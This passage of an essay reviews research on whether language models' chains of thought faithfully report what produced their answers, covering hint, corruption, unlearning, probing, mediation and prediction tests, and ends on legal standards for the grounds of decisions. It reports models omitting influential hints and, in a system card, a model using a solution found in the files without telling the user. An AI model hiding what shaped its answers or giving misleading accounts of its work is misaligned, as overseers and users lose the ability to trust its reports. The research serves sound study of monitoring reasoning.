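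*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar cases by testing models' explanations with experiments. In some of them, the chain of thought asserted no false cause but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. Nostalgebraist is right that a complete list of influences is too much to ask, but an explanation can still mislead by omitting one that its reader would have wanted to allow for. This suggests that it is reasonable to require disclosure only of influences of that kind. A chatbot need not mention that it learned medicine from textbooks, since everyone would expect that, but the patient does need to know that it deferred to her doctor.

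### When the hint is right

Most hint tests are poorly suited to finding a sound reason that played no part in the answer. Turpin and colleagues biased their models towards wrong answers, and Young chose each hinted option at random from the three wrong ones. An argument for a wrong option nearly always contains a mistake, so a doctor could have objected to the recommendation of a guardian without knowing about the grading code. To produce sound reasons that played no part in the answer, a test needs some correct hints.

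A few studies have included correct hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) chose hints from every option except the model's first answer, so some hints could be correct. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, each with a developer's note stating that the answer was A. The note was wrong for 299 puzzles and right for 146. The model mentioned the note in 94.6% of the cases where it was wrong, but in only 1.4% of those where it was right.

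The second figure is weaker evidence against the model's explanations than it seems. Without a note, the model had solved every puzzle but one, so a correct note had almost no wrong answers to change. A correct note also agrees with the model's reasoning, so it may prompt no comment, while a wrong note creates a conflict for the model to resolve. But correct notes did reduce how often the model rechecked its work, from about 62% of the puzzles without a note to 45%. They seem to have made the model stop sooner without being the basis for its answers.

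*Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* avoids this problem by counting a correct hint only where the model had first answered wrongly. All 30 models disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Because some models might have found the right answer on a second attempt without the hint, the researcher asked each question without it five times in total and dropped any question the model ever got right. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but every model still disclosed correct hints less often.

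Some of the remaining difference may be due to question difficulty. Correct hints appeared only on questions the model had got wrong, while wrong hints appeared on nearly all questions. Cornish and Rogers note that Chen and colleagues found less disclosure on harder questions. Even so, the result suggests that tests with wrong hints overstate how often models disclose an influence when their arguments look good.

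One of the correct hints shows why these cases are difficult to judge. A law question described a buyer who agreed orally to pay $100,000, later signed a contract for $110,000, and wanted to use the oral agreement in court. The question came with metadata that gave the answer as B. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the relevant rule, correctly concluded that a court would not admit the evidence, and added that the metadata "confirms" this. One judge model attributed the answer to the legal argument, and the other attributed it to the metadata. Both readings fit the text, because the legal argument is sound and doesn't show whether the model would have accepted it without the metadata.

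Programming tasks raise a related problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tasks in which a solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The code may work, so a user who tests it will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the model can solve problems of this kind, when it has only shown that it can find and copy an answer. Not mentioning the copied solution is an omission, which becomes a false explanation if the model also describes how it supposedly worked the solution out.

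A better hint test would start with questions that a model gets wrong on every one of many attempts. The experimenters would give it a correct hint on some runs and a wrong hint on others, using the same questions so that difficulty didn't differ between the two. They would keep the runs in which the model switched to the hinted option, have experts check whether its arguments were sound, and compare how often it disclosed the hint when its argument was sound and when it was unsound.

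Even this would not show which of the sound arguments had no effect on the answer, because a correct hint might influence the answer directly or through the argument. To tell which, the experimenters would have to keep the hint in place and interfere with the argument.

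## Tests of whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

In a *corruption test*, researchers alter or remove the reasoning a model has written, leave the question and any hint unchanged, and check whether the answer changes. The test rests on an assumption close to Davidson's, that a stated reason explains an answer only if it helped cause it. The test doesn't measure whether the reasoning mentions the hint, so the same chain of thought can fail a hint test and pass a corruption test.

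### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and later studies have adapted them. The original tests used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

- **Early answering.** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
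- **Adding mistakes.** A second model put an error into one sentence. The first model then wrote the rest of the reasoning from that point and answered.
- **Filler.** They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model benefits only from having more text, and so more computation, before its answer.
- **Paraphrasing.** A second model reworded the reasoning, in case the original wording carried hidden information that helped the first model.

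In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The model relied on its reasoning much more in some subjects than others. Reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on the algebra problems. Filler did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing hardly reduced it, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording seems to explain why reasoning helped. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning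 when it can already answer without it.

They call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model writes it when the conclusion is already certain, and point out that such reasoning may still be faithful. They also couldn't check the tests themselves, because they had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers.

### Needing the reasoning and using it

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They took a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeats the experiment with three other families of models and reports a correlation of 0.91 between this measure and accuracy.

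Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. A model that gets 95% of questions right both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time, whatever its reasoning is like. Very weak models could also score as unfaithful, because they tended to pick the same option regardless of the question. When the experimenters ordered the options differently in the two conditions, one tiny model's unfaithfulness score fell by 73 percentage points.

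The measure therefore shows whether a model *needs* its reasoning, which is different from whether the model uses it. Someone who could do a sum in her head may still work it out on paper and read the answer off the page. Her written working then produced her answer, although she would have given the same one without it.

An edit to a model's reasoning is more informative if it implies only one correct answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write an intermediate record, such as a marking checklist for a chemistry answer, and derive a result from it. They edited the record so that it implied a different result. In the chemistry task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a mark that matched its own checklist 83% of the time, and it followed an edited checklist equally often. When predicting a short computer program's output, it gave an answer that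 matched its own step-by-step record 74% of the time, but it followed an edited record only 17% of the time. It could presumably work out the program's output directly, whereas the mark depended on the checklist.

Some of the failures may have been calculation errors, because the gap largely disappeared when the models only had to pass the record to an external tool that computed the result. This arrangement also guarantees that the result depends on the record, which helps anyone who wants to correct a model by editing its checklist.

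### When a model notices the tampering

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is altered, the original reasoning may still have contributed to that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates this with a shopper who has five apples and buys three more. The experimenter changes "three" to "seven" in the model's reasoning, which now gives a total of 12. The model may continue with 12, answer 8 without comment as if the altered step were absent, or write that the problem says three, not seven, and correct the total to 8. A test that records only the final answer cannot distinguish the last two responses, although a model that corrects its reasoning is clearly taking it into account.

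Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, tested whether a model doing simple addition uses the steps it writes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 sums with reasoning in a fixed form. For 111 + 435, the reasoning was "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the model gets 541 from the 511 just before it, changing that 511 to 611 should make it write 641. The model followed such changes only 21.1% of the time.

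Changing one step of the reasoning may leave the answer unchanged, partly because the reasoning repeats some numbers. The number 511 appears twice, and when Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model followed the change every time. The final sum appears three times before the reply. Changing only the last copy never altered the reply, but changing the last two altered it 99.2% of the time. Testing only one copy would have wrongly suggested that the model wasn't using the number, when it was relying on both copies. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) similarly reports that altering a single step seldom has a meaningful effect, because a model can usually recover the answer from the other steps.

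Kang and colleagues also found that the test changes what it measures. As a model computes each token, it draws on some earlier tokens more than others, a pattern called *attention*. They recorded these patterns on unaltered sums and imposed them on altered ones, so that the model had to process the altered number as it would a normal one. The model then followed the change 73.3% of the time. It did so only 14.7% of the time when they imposed patterns from other altered sums, so the effect did not come merely from imposing a pattern. The model seems to rely on the written number in ordinary use and to stop relying on it when the number looks wrong.

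Similarly, an editor might secretly change a figure in her referee's notes to see whether he uses them. If he spots the wrong figure, goes back to the paper and reaches the same verdict, she can't conclude that he ignored his notes.

Other responses do suggest that the model wrote its reasoning to reach an answer it already had. Kang and colleagues let the model continue after an error and labelled 60 responses by hand. It openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the remaining 23.3%, it either added a needless step that cancelled the error or gave the right sum after working that led to a wrong one. Even the open corrections are ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the error only by comparing it with an answer it had already worked out. Three-digit addition is easy enough for the model to work out the answer before writing its reasoning,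 so a model may depend more on its reasoning when the problem is hard.

### Making a model unlearn a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning does not delete the knowledge from the model. Suppose it says that a penny will sink because copper is denser than water. If experimenters remove the sentence, the model may still answer correctly because it still knows about copper. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore alter the model's parameters instead:

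1. The model writes its reasoning and answers.
2. The experimenters take one sentence of the reasoning and train the model to find that sentence less likely.
3. They ask the question again and make the model answer without reasoning.
4. They restore the original model and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

If *y* is the original answer, *M* the original model and *M*\* the model after unlearning a sentence, the sentence's score is the fall in the probability of that answer:

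$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{*}).$$

The whole chain of thought passes if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. The answer could also change because the training damaged the model, so Tutek and colleagues checked the model's answers to other questions. After unlearning, Llama-3-8B gave the same answers as before to 96% to 98% of other questions from the same sets, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

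A change in the answer is good evidence that the model was using what the sentence states. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it wasn't, since the unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also found that the steps that mattered most by this test were not the ones people found plausible as explanations, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how convincing an explanation seems.

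In the third step the model answers without reasoning, so the written sentence cannot influence that answer. Unlike a corruption test, this test can show that the sentence reports something the model relies on even when it doesn't write the sentence. An explanation written after the answer could in principle pass for the same reason.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

If researchers can predict a model's answer before the model writes any reasoning, the reasoning may seem to have no effect on the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

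They recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference. This gives a *probe*, which scores a new question by how far its activations point towards "yes". They measured the probe's accuracy as the chance that it gives a random "yes" question a higher score than a random "no" question, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was at least 0.988 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. It was lower on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task on which reasoning improved the models' own accuracy most.

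Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations in the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. One model had labelled a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible, but when pushed, it wrote that he was a basketball player and labelled the sentence plausible. In other cases the model's premises stayed true, but its conclusion did not follow from them. The push continued while the model gave its answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself and not only on an earlier decision. On the one reasoning model they tried, pushing had little effect.

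A model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still change because of the reasoning. Similarly, a referee may lean towards rejection after reading the abstract but change his mind if the statistics turn out to be sound. Cox and colleagues' own corruption tests suggest that this was often true of the models. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed the reasoning. But when the experimenters substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half of its answers.

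### Measuring how much of a hint works through the reasoning

*Mediation analysis* separates a hint's direct influence on an answer from the influence that works through the reasoning. Experimenters collect the reasoning that a model writes with a hint and without one, and then swap the two. Here is an example with invented numbers for the chance that a model answers B:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
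|---|---|---|
| **Question without the hint** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Question with the hint** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The hint and the reasoning it produces together raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.8, a rise of 0.7. If the experimenters remove the hint but keep the reasoning written under it, the chance is 0.6. The *indirect effect*, which passes through the reasoning, is therefore

$$0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5,$$

so 0.5 of the 0.7 rise passes through the reasoning. The *direct effect* comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning:

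$$0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3.$$

The two effects add up to more than 0.7 because they partly overlap. Once the new reasoning is in place, the hint adds only another 0.2. The comparison also requires reasoning that does not mention the hint. If the reasoning included a professor's preference for B, moving it to the other question would move the hint too.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava used this method, along with two of the earlier tests, on chains of thought that had failed a hint test. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata that contained the answer, and black squares that marked an option. Their three main models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they repeated part of the work on two larger ones. For the main models, at least 80% of the changed answers failed the hint test, whichever hint and question set were used.

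Many of these chains of thought passed another test. The table below adds up the counts for all hints and question sets. A chain of thought passes the filler test if replacing it with an ellipsis changes the answer, and it passes the unlearning test if making the model unlearn one of its steps changes the answer.

| Model | Changed answers that failed the hint test | Passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
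|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 of 755 (99%) | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 of 4,910 (93%) | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 of 2,538 (99%) | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 593 of 673 (88%) | 151 of 587 (26%) | Not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 of 987 (90%) | 32 of 890 (4%) | Not run |

The last two columns cover only the failures that Zaman and Srivastava could test. Llama-3-8B often wrote nothing usable after a hint, and the unlearning test works only if a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning.

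These results support the claim that an explanation can leave out a hint and still help produce the answer. The support is weaker for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The filler test checks whether the argument made a difference by removing it and leaving the hint in place. When the hint was metadata, the model kept the hinted answer in 658 of 659 cases after its reasoning was removed. Its reasoning may have contributed something, but in those 658 cases the hint alone was enough.

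Zaman and Srivastava also suspected that models leave hints out because any explanation has to be selective. To test this, they had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention the hint. If *n* responses chose the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

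With the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at 16 explanations but stayed below 0.5 for the other two main models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it exceeded 0.8 at 32 explanations. Sampling more explanations made little difference for metadata and black squares, with exceptions such as Qwen-3-32B. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

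That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. A model that mentions a hint in only one explanation out of eight has about an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and a user normally reads only one. They reply that if the mentions were due to chance, the probability of at least one mention should have risen with more samples for every kind of hint. But it would barely rise for a model that almost never mentions black squares, whatever caused the few mentions it made. The experiment does show that many models *can* report a professor's influence, which is useful because developers could train them to do it more often.

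The mediation results are better evidence for their case. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three main models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Metadata hints mostly influenced the answer directly, while black squares mostly influenced it through the reasoning. The larger models also showed indirect effects, but Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer *less* likely when the hint was metadata.

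An indirect effect does not mean the reasoning was good. In one example, the hint led a model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. If the answer depended on that step, the reason was operative but unsound. A reader of the reasoning would still not learn why the model misread the phrase.

Zaman and Srivastava used another model to judge whether an explanation acknowledged the hint. In a check on 100 cases, this model identified only 31% of the acknowledgements found by human labelling. They therefore repeated the filler and unlearning tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint, and the results hardly changed.

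### From causing an answer to being the reason for it

A chain of thought can cause a model's answer even if its argument doesn't, because the last line often states the answer and the model may simply copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) presents evidence that this affects corruption tests. On school maths problems, errors inserted near the end of the reasoning sharply reduced a model's accuracy. When the experimenters removed only the closing line that gave the answer and kept the reasoning, this sensitivity shrank nearly twentyfold in a 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the apparent effect of the reasoning had come mostly from that line.

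The earlier steps can still produce the answer indirectly, if the model uses them to reach the last line of its reasoning and then copies that line into its reply. A test on finished reasoning can miss this because the last line is already written. The mistake test of Lanham and colleagues partly avoids this problem because the model rewrites everything after the mistake, including the last line.

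*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises the same worry about a model that makes navigation decisions from images. Replacing the model's reasoning changed its decisions, but it might only have copied a phrase such as "turn right". The researchers therefore ran a second test that kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion. This alteration is more natural, but a model that only copied the direction would still follow the reversed one. Reversing the considerations and leaving the stated direction unchanged would be more informative.

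The case of Davidson's climber shows that a reason also has to produce the act through what the agent saw in it. Experimenters could come closer to testing this by leaving a model's reasoning untouched and adding a fact to the question that makes the reasoning's main point irrelevant. For example, if a model argues that a patient has gout because her toe is suddenly red and swollen, they could add that she dropped a brick on it an hour ago. The model should then become less confident of gout if it bases its answer on the symptoms, but not if it only copies the conclusion of its reasoning.

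Cox and colleagues changed models' answers with misleading reasoning that the models had not written, much as somebody else's notes can sway a person. This shows that a model uses the reasoning it is given, but not that the reasoning it writes records what was already influencing it. A hint may have shaped the argument without appearing in it.

A causal test cannot settle whether models have reasons at all, because a change in the answer does not by itself show that the model treated anything as counting in favour of that answer.

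### What would falsify a claim about a later explanation

An explanation that a model gives after answering cannot have produced the answer, but it might draw on the same internal cause. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for judging evidence that it does. In the paper's experiments, the question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain the choice, two of them mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third about 6% of the time.

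The expert's opinion may still have influenced an explanation that doesn't mention the expert, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations. In one test, activations from the stage at which a model answered were copied into the stage at which it explained its answer. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the scale used, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Almost any activations copied from elsewhere would apparently have had a similar effect, so the shift was not evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

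The standard generalises this comparison by requiring researchers to repeat each test with a control that matches the supposed cause as closely as possible but carries no information about it. They should count only the effect beyond the control's, and fix the rules before seeing the final results. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that very accurately indicated which option the expert had named. Removing it had a small but reliable effect on what the model was about to write, larger than the effect of removing a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the result did not meet the standard. A comparison with random directions alone, which is the kind Cox and colleagues made for their probes, would have missed this. Their effects were much larger, but scrambled labels would be a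 useful further check.

A failed test does not prove that an explanation ignores the cause of the answer, because the cause might act through some part of the model that nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh therefore allows only one negative verdict, "not established". The standard can show that a piece of evidence fails to support the claim that a model's explanation draws on the real cause, but it can't show that the claim is false.

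A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass on one measure, but the edits to its activations were about 3 to 12 times larger than those in the comparison runs, and a larger edit might have a larger effect whatever information it carries. An experiment with edits of equal size would remove this doubt. The model may also have been responding to disagreement rather than to the option the expert named, because its answer stayed the same while the expert's choice changed, so the expert agreed with it in one version and contradicted it in the other. An experiment could rule this out by having the expert disagree with the model in both versions, naming a different option each time.

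## Tests of whether an explanation fits the rest of the model's conduct

Another test compares a model's explanation of one answer with its answers to other questions, without altering the model. If a model says that it marked an essay down for poor grammar, it should mark down other ungrammatical essays too. The underlying assumption is close to von Wright's view that the reason for an act is the one that fits the agent's other conduct. The comparison does not check whether the stated reason produced the answer.

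### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation has high *simulatability* if people who read it can predict what the model will do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions on which the explanation seems to bear.
3. A reader works out what the explanation implies about each question, and sets aside those about which it implies nothing.
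4. The first model answers the remaining questions. The explanation's *precision* is the share of these answers that the reader predicted correctly.

GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

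On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Both models did better when explaining which of two replies people would prefer. Whether a model wrote its explanation before or after answering made little difference. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how convincing people found the explanations.

To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect some reasons that played no part in an answer. But this check used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every forced explanation argued for a wrong answer. The test might still pass a sound reason for the right answer that played no part in the model's choice.

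### What the explanation adds

High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because a reader may be able to predict the answers without it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how other programs would classify texts. They chose texts so that the programs had misclassified half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several sets of texts, predictors given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, evidently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the programs. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

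Newer studies therefore measure how much an explanation improves on predictions made without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. With *A* for the predictors' accuracy,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. The study mostly used real records, such as those of heart patients, and paired each one with another that differed in at most two features. Over 7,000 pairs, the gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

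These predictors were language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made similar predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for weak models and 15 for strong ones. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations were faithful, since an explanation can help with prediction without describing how the model reached its answer.

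### Consistency seen from outside

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most faithfulness tests, including hint tests and corruption tests, measure only *self-consistency*. These tests compare a model's outputs with one another, and a model could be consistent even if separate internal processes produced its answers and its explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank liken such testing to a police officer's questioning a suspect for hours in the hope of a contradiction. If none appears, the officer may just not have asked the right question. A test of the model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which records signs that a suspect can't easily suppress.

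Existing tests gave widely different results when run on the same models and tasks. On one task, the scores for Llama 2 7B ranged from 1% to 65%. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also found that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially. The disagreement alone doesn't show which tests are wrong, because they check different things. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to find out by editing what models know, so that researchers have independent grounds for saying which explanation is right. It reports shortcomings in existing measures, though its conclusions depend on whether the edits worked.

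The argument applies fully to prediction tests but is too strong for corruption tests. An experimenter who changes a model's reasoning and sees the answer change learns something about what caused the answer without looking inside the model, just as a doctor can learn that a drug works without knowing how.

Parcalabescu and Frank also call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, but this is doubtful for single answers. A model that answers partly at random might explain one answer truthfully and give a different answer next time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that such randomness limited the possible gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, to about 78%. The model's actual gain was 36%, so randomness was not the main reason its explanations fell short.

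### A rule that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The model marks Mrs Lee as urgent and explains that it marks patients as urgent when their blood pressure is dangerously low. Hers is, and that is a good reason to see her quickly. But the model responds only to whether a patient's notes mention an ambulance. Ten more patients then arrive.

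| Patients | Low blood pressure? | Ambulance in the notes? | Stated rule predicts | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | Yes | Urgent | Urgent |
| Five | No | No | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| One, with a broken ankle | No | Yes | Not urgent | Urgent |

The stated rule predicts nine of the ten answers. If a reader would have predicted five without it, the gain is

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8,$$

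or 80%, more than twice the highest gain among the 18 real models, although blood pressure had no effect on any of the answers.

The rule is a good approximation of what the model does. But it is false on the causal view as an explanation of why the model marked Mrs Lee as urgent, because the model would have done the same if her blood pressure had been normal.

Von Wright's criterion gives a less stable answer, because it depends on which patients happen to arrive. The stated rule fits most of the model's conduct, but the ambulance rule fits all of it, so someone who thought of both would have grounds to prefer the ambulance rule. If the patient with the broken ankle had never arrived, both rules would have fitted every answer. Low blood pressure would then have been the more natural reason to give, since it makes better sense of calling a patient urgent. A defender of the causal view would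 reply that the explanation was false even before anyone saw an answer that exposed it. Anscombe would ask whether the model understood itself as marking Mrs Lee urgent because of her blood pressure. The pattern of answers can't settle that, and the question may not apply to a language model.

The hospital needs to know what causes the model to mark a patient as urgent. If the hospital stops mentioning ambulances in its notes, the model will stop marking anyone as urgent, and nobody could have predicted that from the stated rule.

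### Does lasting success show a causal link?

The main objection to prediction tests is that a reason that had no effect on the answers can still predict them well if it is correlated with the real cause. In the hospital, serious illness both lowers patients' blood pressure and leads people to call ambulances for them, so low blood pressure and arrival by ambulance are correlated.

Some experimental results support this objection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanations with ones from models outside its family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5's instead of GPT-5's, for example). Average gains by family were 28% to 33% with these substitutes and 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that one model's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage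 points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 on average. Most of the benefit evidently doesn't require information about how the particular model works. But models trained on similar text may give the same answer for the same reason, so one model's explanation could be true of another.

One reply is that lasting predictive success is itself evidence of a causal link. Capraru treated the general match between people's reasons and their actions as the same kind of evidence. If the blood pressure rule kept predicting the model's behavior in a hospital where every patient came by ambulance, it would be hard to believe that blood pressure had no effect on that behavior.

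The small advantage of models' own explanations, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, also supports this reply. It appeared in all five model families, including one whose models do not write separate reasoning before they answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain its behaviour described its own current behaviour better than a second model did. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But this information could be about their general habits, and a model could describe these accurately without being able to tell what produced a particular answer.

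The reply is right that lasting success needs a causal explanation, but the stated reason need not be the cause. It may only be connected to the cause, as low blood pressure is connected to ambulances because serious illness leads to both. If success continues where such connections would normally not hold, it is better evidence that the stated reason is the cause.

Training can also make a model's explanations and behaviour match. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Self-CTRL* with models' rules for refusing requests. In one version, they rewarded a model for stating rules that fitted its existing behaviour. A second model that read these rules then predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. Such rules are useful to an auditor, but the training rewards any rule that fits the behaviour, whether or not it identifies the cause.

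In the other version, Pres and colleagues trained the model to follow the rules it stated, and its failures on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Such training may make a stated rule guide the model's answers, much as people can start acting on a reason they first made up, but it would not change what produced the model's earlier answers.

### Questions that separate a reason from the real cause

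To find out whether blood pressure or the ambulance matters, the hospital needs cases in which they predict different answers. Most new patients won't provide one, because the two usually go together. The hospital could instead give the model altered copies of Mrs Lee's notes and see which ones it still marks as urgent.

| What the model responds to | Normal blood pressure, ambulance kept | Low blood pressure, ambulance deleted | Normal blood pressure, ambulance deleted |
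|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure only | Not urgent | Urgent | Not urgent |
| Ambulance only | Urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Either is enough | Urgent | Urgent | Not urgent |
| Both are needed | Not urgent | Not urgent | Not urgent |

The hospital should try each version several times in case the model's answers vary. If either factor alone is enough to produce the answer, the hospital can't tell from the altered notes whether blood pressure contributed to the original answer or would only have mattered without the ambulance. The other patterns are easier to interpret, because the hospital has changed the suspected causes one at a time instead of waiting to see which rule fits.

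Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on paired questions of this kind, one with a hint and one without. They rewarded chains of thought that let a reader predict what the model would answer without the hint. This raised readers' scores by 35 points on a measure of how well they recognise both when a hint changed the answer and when it did not. Similar training with more general related questions improved predictions by only 2 points. The improvement on hints did not extend to hints that argued *against* an option, so the models had not learned to report every kind of influence.

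Changing one well-chosen detail of a case can cast doubt on a stated reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A preference for saving women can explain both choices, but the stated principle can't. If the experimenters had tested only more dilemmas in which swerving would kill women, the principle could have looked reliable.

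Investigators have to think of a factor, such as the ambulance or the sex of the pedestrians, before they can test whether it matters. Ordinary prediction tests can help them find such factors, because a wrong prediction identifies a case to examine. The stated rule's only wrong prediction is for the patient with the broken ankle, and asking why the model called that patient urgent could lead the hospital to consider the ambulance.

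## When law and users need the real basis of a decision

A hospital that only wants to know whether Mrs Lee needs a doctor can measure her blood pressure and ignore how the model reached its answer. But the hospital needs to know about the ambulance before it trusts the model with other patients. Courts reviewing a decision face a similar choice. They can ask whether any good reason supports the decision, or whether the reason someone offers for it was the real one. American courts use both standards, for different kinds of decision.

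### Holding agencies to the grounds they gave

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) set out the rule for government agencies. While the Commission was reviewing a utility company's plans to reorganise, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission decided that other preferred shareholders could exchange their shares for stock in the new company, but that the managers had to give up the shares they had bought for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It found no dishonesty, but based its decision on the ground that courts had already forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

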